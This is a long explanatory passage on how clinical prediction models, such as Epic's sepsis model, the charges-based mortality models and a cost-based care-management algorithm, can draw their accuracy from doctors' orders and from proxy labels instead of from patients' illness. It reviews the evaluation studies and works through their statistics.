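Suppose, for example, that doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients. 100 of them have a high result, and 30 of those die. The other 100 have a middling result, and 10 of those die. Of the 800 untested patients, 24 die (3%). If all 800 would have had middling results, the order adds a lot of information beyond the result, since among patients with middling results, 10% of those with an order die, compared with 3% of those without one. If all 800 would have had low results, the result alone could explain every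 difference in death rates, and the order might add nothing. The records are identical in both cases, so they can't show which is true, and adding more patients of the same kind would not help. Distinguishing the two cases would require testing patients whom doctors had seen no reason to test.

### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues asked how well a model could perform without test results. They used billing data on 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data contained no laboratory results, vital signs or doctors' notes. A bill for a patient with a heart attack might list an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests (for heart damage), aspirin and a bed with a heart monitor.

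They trained models on three sets of inputs:

1. Demographic data, such as age, sex, race, marital status and type of insurance.
2. The same data plus the circumstances of admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the specialty of the admitting doctor.
3. All of this plus every charge up to the end of the first calendar day. A neural network read the charges as a sequence of up to 100 items.

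They compared the third set with a well-known 2018 model by Rajkomar and colleagues, which used the full records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The last two columns below convert each AUROC into the number of pairs out of 100 in which the model gives the higher score to the wrong patient.

| Outcome | AUROC, charges | AUROC, full record | Wrong pairs, charges | Wrong pairs, full record |
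|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11 | 5 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18 | 14 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29 | 23 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse than the full-record model. That is fair for predicting long stays, but for predicting deaths the full-record model makes fewer than half as many ranking errors. The charges model's score of 0.89 for deaths is still high, given that its inputs include no blood pressure readings.

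Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a developer who reports an AUROC of 0.89 for hospital deaths has not shown that the model can tell doctors anything new, because the model may reach that score by inferring what doctors already suspect from the care they order. They want developers to show first that a full-record model beats a baseline that uses only care-process features, and then that the improvement comes from data that do not depend on a clinician's suspicion, such as raw images.

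The comparison by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cannot show how much the full-record model relied on doctors' actions. The two models used different patients, and the researchers acknowledge that a direct comparison was impossible. Most of the differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. It had half an hour of data for a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m., whereas the full-record model had 24 hours. The charges model also had to work across 973 hospitals instead of two. A fairer test might have narrowed the gap between them.

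Even equal scores on the same patients would not prove that two models use the same information. Very sick patients have abnormal vital signs and also get many tests, so a model that uses only vital signs might rank patients in much the same order as one that uses only hospital charges.

The baseline is also an imperfect measure of what doctors already know. It includes age, which predicts death independently of doctors' judgment, and simple demographic and admission data accounted for most of its performance. The study did not collect doctors' own predictions. Beating the baseline also does not show that a model adds to what doctors know, because its extra accuracy could come from notes in the full record where doctors state their conclusions.

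In a better version of the test, developers would train one model on care-process features, one on bodily measurements and one on both, using the same patients at the same moment. They would then compare the combined model with the one trained only on care-process features. If adding the measurements improves the predictions by almost nothing, the developers have little basis for claiming that the model detects something doctors have missed.

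### Legitimate uses and changing habits

Orders can still be good predictors, and Agniel and colleagues want analysts to model the care process explicitly. A researcher with insurance claims but no test results could use short gaps between tests to guess which results were abnormal. For a hospital manager forecasting how many beds will be free next week, it doesn't matter whether the forecast comes from blood chemistry or from doctors' concern. Nor does it matter for ranking patients already under investigation, as with the lactate order.

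Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues agree about staffing and planning, and they suggest another use. If a model based on doctors' actions predicts low risk for a patient but a model that reads the patient's lung scan predicts high risk, somebody should review the case, because either the doctor has missed something or the scan model is wrong.

Relying on laboratory orders becomes a problem when the model is meant to correct or anticipate the doctor's judgment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that has learned from the order may still predict a high risk. The doctor may then investigate further to find the reason for the prediction, even though it reflects only the doctor's original suspicion. Sepsis alerts can fail in a similar way.

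A model that relies on orders also depends on doctors' ordering habits staying the same. Suppose doctors at a hospital order a certain test for 100 of every 1,000 patients. Of those 100 patients, 20 die, as do 9 of the other 900. Predicting death from the order alone gives an AUROC of about 0.80. The hospital then starts giving the test to everyone on arrival. The patients are no sicker than before and 29 still die, but a model that uses only the order, and learned to assign a 20% risk to patients who have it, now predicts 200 deaths. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 because it assigns every patient the same risk.

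Test-ordering habits change over time, toward more tests or fewer. Agniel and colleagues note that more than a dozen countries have run campaigns to reduce unnecessary tests. They warn that a model built on their data, from two Boston hospitals, might be useful only there, and they recommend that developers update such models as care changes. Even at one hospital, doctors can order the same test for different reasons. When Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues predicted outcomes after heart attacks, a model trained only on heart-attack patients did better than one trained on all admissions. They suggest that a general model has to account for too many different reasons for the same action, although specialised models can also do better for other reasons.

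### Models trained on whole patient histories

Newer models process a patient's history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. Its average AUROC is about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 after ten years. Shmatko and colleagues note that next-event predictions often follow from an acute illness or from doctors refining a diagnosis over weeks or months.

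Delphi-2M does not use laboratory tests, so it cannot learn from their timing, but it did learn where diagnoses came from. UK Biobank combines questionnaires with records from family doctors, hospitals and registries, but does not have every source for every participant. If someone's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses recorded only there. A model can therefore learn that one hospital diagnosis predicts others because it shows that the person's hospital records are present.

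Shmatko and colleagues measured this effect in Delphi-2M. For diseases found only in hospital records, the model predicted rates that were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, a bloodstream infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Some of this difference is surely real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data, but they do not estimate how much of the eightfold difference is an artefact.

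Without retraining, Delphi-2M had an average AUROC of 0.67 on Danish registers, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. This is encouraging evidence that many of the patterns hold in another country, but weaker evidence about the record-source problem, because AUROC does not measure calibration.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) directly measured the contribution of testing patterns in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. The model predicts which of 162 complications will newly appear in a patient's record within two years.

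To limit what the model could learn from orders, they used only 39 routine measurements, averaged repeat tests from the same day and filled in missing values. These steps hid which substances the laboratory had measured at each visit, but not how many days had measurements or how far apart those days were. They argue that routine panels weaken the link between a test and a doctor's suspicion, since a sodium value usually means that someone ordered a standard set of tests, not that a doctor was worried about sodium.

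They then trained a model on only the number of measurements and the time they spanned. Its average AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. When they scrambled which substance each value belonged to, the AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the predictions rest on the identity and values of the measurements "rather than ordering".

That conclusion is too strong. The values clearly matter, but the model given no values still got nearly two-thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the full model's score. Scrambling shows that the full model needs the right values, but it doesn't rule out that the model also uses how often patients were tested. The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much the full model relies on testing patterns, because sicker patients have both more tests and worse results.

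Lübberstedt and colleagues also checked whether the model was detecting investigations that were about to produce a diagnosis. They removed complications recorded within 90 days of the last measurement and tested the model again. The AUROC for death barely changed (0.697 to 0.696), while the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. For slower conditions, this is good evidence that the model does more than detect a diagnosis already in progress. Infections are harder to judge because many of them begin and end within weeks.

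The AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial infections and from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections on intensive-care records from Boston. Lübberstedt and colleagues link the drop mainly to differences in how German and American hospitals code diagnoses, but acknowledge that they cannot separate this from differences between the patients. Different testing habits could also have contributed. A counts-only model might have helped to show this, but they did not report one for the Boston data.

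The largest of these projects, a family of models called Comet, has no comparable check. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained Comet on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database that pools records from hospitals using health-record software made by the American company Epic. Comet simulates many possible futures for a patient, one event at a time. If a diagnosis appears in 12 of 60 simulations, the predicted risk is 20%. The events include visits, medication orders and procedures, so as Comet learns to predict the next event, it learns what clinicians tend to do next.

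Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks, and it generally matched or beat models built for each one. One set of tests covered patients who were later diagnosed with a liver, pancreatic, bile-duct or rheumatic disease. For most of these diseases, the largest Comet model estimated at least a 10% risk of the correct diagnosis for more than a quarter of the patients, weeks before they were diagnosed.

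Waxler and colleagues withheld from Comet the tests and notes from the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. But a patient with suspected pancreatic cancer may already have had blood tests, a scan and a referral at earlier visits, all of which Comet could use. They state that their analysis does not address whether the early warnings reflect investigations already under way. The comparison with other models does not resolve this either, because a model can outperform others by inferring doctors' intentions more accurately.

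Epic now calls the technology Curiosity. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, twenty healthcare organisations are validating it, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. In *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, Epic promises to evaluate each use separately. A hospital that wants to forecast lengths of stay may not need to know where Curiosity's accuracy comes from, but one that wants early warning of pancreatic cancer should find out how many of the warnings come before a doctor has ordered the first scan.

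## The Epic Sepsis Model and doctors' existing suspicions

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care.

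An alert is therefore most useful if it comes before doctors suspect sepsis. Epic supplies a model for this purpose, the Epic Sepsis Model, with its health-record software. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

### The first version

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression. Training chooses the weights β that minimise the average loss plus a penalty for large weights, which limits overfitting:

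(1/n) Σᵢ L(f_β(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · ‖β‖

Here ‖β‖ measures the overall size of the weights, and λ sets how much that size counts against the model.

Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic used more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to develop the model. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and antibiotics. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic, the score could rise even though nothing in the patient's body had changed. If the antibiotic input had a weight of 1, for example, the order would multiply the predicted odds of sepsis by about 2.7.

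The label also came from doctors' decisions. Karandeep Singh, who studied the model at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills. The company set the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and some of its inputs were things doctors do when they begin to suspect it.

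Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on data from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

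The lower AUROC does not by itself show that the model relied on doctors' suspicions, because the Michigan researchers also used a different hospital, definition of sepsis and time of onset. Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Results elsewhere also varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across three studies, with results at individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

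Epic disputed the Michigan study. A company spokesperson told TechTarget (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*) that the researchers had chosen a threshold that produced more false positives and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. The spokesperson also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

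The complaint about the threshold does not apply to the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. A better argument is that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics. But the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one (6,971 divided by 183). The other 660 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received timely antibiotics anyway.

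### Cutting the record at the first order

Kamran and colleagues measured how well the model worked before doctors acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, a period that includes all of the earlier study. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these hospitalisations (4.9%).

Nobody records the moment when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so Kamran and colleagues used a recognition proxy, a recorded action taken as the time by which clinicians suspected the illness. They worked as follows:

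1. They listed four kinds of order that suggest a doctor is investigating or treating sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) and a lactate test.
2. For each patient with sepsis, they found the earliest of these orders and the time when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.
3. They discarded every score that the model had produced after a cut-off. They tried three cut-offs: discharge, the time when the patient met the criteria, and the first order if that came earlier.
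4. They took the highest remaining score as the score for the whole stay.
5. They calculated the AUROC from these scores.

Suppose a patient scores 2 and then 4, a doctor orders a blood culture, and the score rises to 13 and then 20. The patient then meets the criteria for sepsis, and the score reaches 45. The stay's score is 45 if all scores up to discharge count, 20 if only those before the patient met the criteria count, and 4, which is too low for an alert, if only those before the blood culture order count.

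At least one of the four orders came before the criteria in 3,193 of the 3,766 stays with sepsis (84.8%), so the third cut-off removed scores from most of them. The results were:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

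The last column is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so flagging patients at random would have matched the 5% in the bottom row.

Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors had recognised sepsis and started treatment. They call this "label leakage", which differs from temporal leakage.

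### How much of the drop comes from the test

Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 would happen with almost any model. Removing scores from a stay can lower its highest score but never raise it. So if researchers remove scores only from stays with sepsis, the AUROC can only fall or stay the same, even if the model doesn't use doctors' orders.

This seems to be roughly what happened at Michigan. The percentages in the table imply that the model wrongly flagged between about 14,000 and 16,500 stays under each of the three cut-offs, and rounding could explain the differences between these counts, so the patients without sepsis must have kept most of their scores.

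Using the highest score also favours long stays, because they give the model more chances to produce a high number. Imagine a worthless model that draws a random number every 20 minutes. One patient gets m numbers and another gets n. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the first patient has it is:

m / (m + n)

At Michigan, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others. Given two such patients, the random model would rank the one with sepsis higher 76% of the time (268/354). But half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission. If the record of the patient with sepsis stops at 5 hours and the other patient's runs for 86 hours, the model would rank the one with sepsis higher about 5% of the time (5/91).

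Real scores change slowly, so the length of a stay matters much less than this. Still, the AUROC of 0.87 probably overstates the model's performance, and the other two probably understate it. This may also be why the last AUROC is slightly below 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48).

Kamran and colleagues recognised part of this problem. The model had less information at the first sign of treatment than when the patient met the criteria, because patients' records held a median of 22 orders for tests and medicines at the earlier point and 79 at the later one.

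In one analysis, they divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders already in the record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. This suggests that a nearly empty record was not the only cause of the drop. The analysis does not address the unequal lengths, because they compared each group with all the patients without sepsis.

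The other check is more informative. They built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, without any of the doctors' orders, and cut its scores at the same points:

| Model | Before the criteria | Before the first order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline lost 0.09 even though it didn't use orders. If the Epic model lost the same amount for the same reasons, its use of doctors' actions could account for only 0.06 of its 0.15 drop. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways. The baseline also reflects some clinical judgement, since a nurse who is worried about a patient may record a worse score.

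Kamran and colleagues also cut the record at each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures and 0.61 before fluids. They suggest that cultures matter more because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis. However, fewer than 30% of the patients with sepsis had an order for fluids, typically a few minutes after they met the criteria. Cutting the record at that order removed very little, so it would have barely changed the AUROC in any case.

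The recognition proxy can be too late or too early. A doctor may worry for an hour before ordering anything, in which case some of the remaining scores still come after recognition. An order may also be unrelated to sepsis. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the criteria, and some of these may have been for a simple infection or for surgery. Cutting the record at such an order discards scores that could have given a real early warning.

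Another study avoids comparing stays of different lengths by checking only whether the alert or the clinician's action came first. According to EHRIntelligence, Schertz and colleagues found in 2023 that clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the model reached the higher thresholds of 8 to 10. Epic objected in Becker's Hospital Review that most of its customers use lower thresholds, which give earlier alerts. That is a fair point about timing, but lower thresholds also produce more false alarms.

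Together, these studies are good evidence that the first version rarely gave doctors at these hospitals a useful early warning. They are weaker evidence that it performed poorly because it relied on doctors' existing suspicions. It did use antibiotics as an input, and its performance dropped more than the baseline's, but the AUROC of 0.47 exaggerates the effect.

Epic replied to Kamran and colleagues, according to another report from Becker's Hospital Review, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients. One of them, the MetroHealth health system, ran a randomised test in an emergency department in Cleveland. MetroHealth reports that patients received antibiotics significantly faster when the system showed the alert to doctors and pharmacists than when it hid the alert. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive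 and out of hospital.

That result is compatible with the Michigan one. An alert can speed up treatment in a busy department even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, perhaps because the pharmacist starts preparing the antibiotic. But a hospital that sends alerts only to doctors may not get the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

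### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method similar to LogitBoost in the pneumonia study. Its training label is based on Sepsis-3, a definition from an international group of experts, instead of on hospital bills. Dutta and colleagues list medications and procedures among its inputs, so the model still uses care-process features.

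*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, but the paper does not state how many hospitals they run.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had first retrained it on its own patients. They used the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid as a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis.

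| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Alerts that were correct | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The positive predictive values (0.13 to 0.26) are for a threshold at which the model detects 60% of sepsis cases. The warning times are only for patients whom the model correctly flagged.

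The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when Wong and colleagues removed the scores that came after doctors had acted. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the patients and the definition of sepsis were different. Even the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the new patients. When both versions were tested on the same patients with the same cut-offs, the second did better at every site, both before patients met the Sepsis-3 definition and before the first order. This is the strongest evidence that Epic reduced the model's reliance on what doctors had already done.

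The high AUROCs are partly due to the choice of patients. The study included people who visited an emergency department and went home, many of whom were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, the median stay without sepsis was only about five hours. These short stays also gave the model few chances to produce a high score by accident. Wong and colleagues suggest that results also differed between sites because the model is better at detecting infections that patients have on arrival than those that develop in hospital.

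In Dutta and colleagues' study of 198,494 encounters in and around Boston, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all patients but 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor on a ward, who needs to know which of the admitted patients will develop sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also excluded some patients whom the model could not help. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from the first hour if the patient did not yet have a blood count, so patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count had no usable score. The share of sepsis cases excluded for this reason ranged from 9.8% at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan.

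### One score per stay or one score per prediction

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the doctor has to decide what to do about each alert when it appears, without knowing how high the patient's score will get during the stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, using both the highest score of each stay and the individual scores. The hospitals had not retrained the model and did not show its scores to staff.

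The patient-level test used one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86.

For the prediction-level test, Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after each patient's admission. Every hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour, and the average, weighted by the number of patients each hour, was only 0.62. At a threshold of 25, there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with about 6 in the patient-level test.

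Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level test is biased in the model's favour. It discards false alerts that patients with sepsis set off long before onset. The patients without sepsis also had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert. At Michigan, Kamran and colleagues had studied only inpatients, whose longer stays left more time for false alerts. Taking the highest score per stay can therefore make the same model look better or worse depending on which patients the researchers include.

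The prediction-level result also depends on how the study is designed. Wong and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the next 8. Both tested retrained models, which probably explains some of the difference from Tuttle and colleagues' result. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. When a test pools all hours, a model can raise its AUROC by giving high scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, even if it cannot tell which new arrivals will develop it.

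Hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts triggered pauses that blocked later alerts that would have been correct.

### Doctors' decisions in the definition of sepsis

Cutting the record at the first order removes doctors' actions from the scores but not from the label. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. An infection is "suspected" if a doctor ordered a culture of a body fluid and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first close to the time of the culture, so a patient whom nobody tests or treats cannot count as a case.

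Write D = 1 if the patient's organ function worsens enough, and T = 1 if doctors order the culture and give the antibiotics at about the same time. The label Y is 1 only if both happen, so:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(D = 1 | x) · P(T = 1 | x, D = 1)

The second term is the doctors' treatment policy. A model trained on this label learns the product of the two terms, and a test that uses the same label cannot separate them.

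Suppose 100 patients have sepsis with a high fever, and another 100 have equally severe sepsis with vague symptoms. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 90 of the first group but only 40 of the second, so the label records 90 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on this label will learn that the second group has less than half the risk of the first. In testing, an alert for any of the 60 untreated patients with vague symptoms will count as a false alarm, although these patients most need an alert. The label can also count a patient without sepsis as a case, if the patient's organs are failing for another reason and the doctor gives antibiotics as a precaution.

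Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis that doctors never treated. This matters because Epic says the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise. The second version's AUROC drops only slightly before the first order, which shows that it can often predict which patients will later count as having sepsis. It doesn't show whether the model finds patients whose sepsis doctors would have missed altogether. To learn that, researchers would also need experts to review the records of untreated patients.

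There are several other definitions of sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues compared three of them on the same encounters:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on the quality of hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Sepsis-3 identified more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. The model did best on SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. SEP-1 dates the onset of sepsis from signs such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate together with organ dysfunction, rather than from an order for a culture or antibiotic. The high AUROC is therefore some evidence that the second version does not work merely by anticipating those orders. But SEP-1 may also be easier to predict, because the model uses vital signs and laboratory results as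 inputs.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only data from before doctors' orders and reported no significant loss of performance under any definition. That is true of blood cultures and antibiotics, where the drop was small or absent, but for lactate tests the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which tends to rise when cases are more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that excluding the later data changed the mix of patients, so the lower AUROC may not be entirely due to the loss of the lactate order. Wong and colleagues found much smaller drops before lactate tests, of 0.02 at most.

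The definition of sepsis may matter as much for the first version. Dutta and colleagues note that this version had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan study and 0.83 in a study by Cull and colleagues. They describe the Michigan study as using a definition based on SEP-1, while Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which resemble the billing data that Epic had used for training. The two studies also covered different hospitals, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

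Even a perfect forecast of Sepsis-3 might come too late to guide treatment. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The second version of Epic's model gave a median warning of 1.9 hours before Sepsis-3 at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth, so a typical alert there would have come after the time these clinicians recommended. But all eight cases were sepsis, and deciding to treat early is easier when reading a short case description than on a busy ward.

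## Health spending and diagnosis codes as stand-ins for illness

A developer who wants to predict how ill people will be next year has no direct record of illness to train on. The developer has to choose a label from bills, diagnosis codes and test results, which, like sepsis labels, depend on what doctors did. The chosen label is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one the developer wants to predict.

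A diagnosis code appears in the record only if the patient sought care and reached a clinic, a doctor recognised the disease, and someone entered the code. Spending depends on the same steps, because insurers pay nothing for an untreated illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names poor medical care and barriers to access as reasons medical data miss disease. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates who ends up in health records using factors from earlier research, including income, education, housing and health insurance.

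Even the last step, entering the code, can depend on money. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of albumin, a protein that doctors add to the fluids of some patients with sepsis. Albumin is expensive, so patients who receive it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Patients on cheaper fluids get the code only if they are severely ill. A researcher who compared the two groups of coded patients would therefore overestimate the benefit of albumin.

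*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses "label bias" to describe outcomes that are only proxies for the ideal ones. Its health care example is a commercial product that chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost.

### Choosing patients by predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

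In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these products. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get for commercial software. The product used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th.

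The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. For each score, Obermeyer and colleagues counted the chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

Those counts rely on diagnosis codes, but physical measurements showed the same pattern. Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses.

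### Accurate about cost and wrong about need

The product was nevertheless well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the predictions against the cost label would have found almost no racial bias.

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 when they compared patients with the same specific conditions.

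Write C for a patient's cost next year, H for the number of chronic conditions, R for the predicted cost and g for the patient's group. The model is calibrated for cost in every group if:

E[C | R, g] = R

Suppose, to keep the example simple, that each condition costs exactly k_g dollars a year in group g, so that C = k_g · H. Then the average number of conditions at a given score is:

E[H | R, g] = R / k_g

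If the health system spends $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 means four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000 therefore requires Black patients to be sicker than white patients. It would apply the same unequal standard even if every prediction were exact.

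A model can learn racial differences in spending even if race is not an input. Its inputs include last year's costs, and a patient who received little care last year will often receive little next year.

The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when researchers compare people who are equally ill. On average, Black patients in the study cost more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

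Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in spending. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children, even with insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. The study does not determine how much each reason contributes. It found that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

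### Changing the label

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores in the remaining third of the data:

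| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
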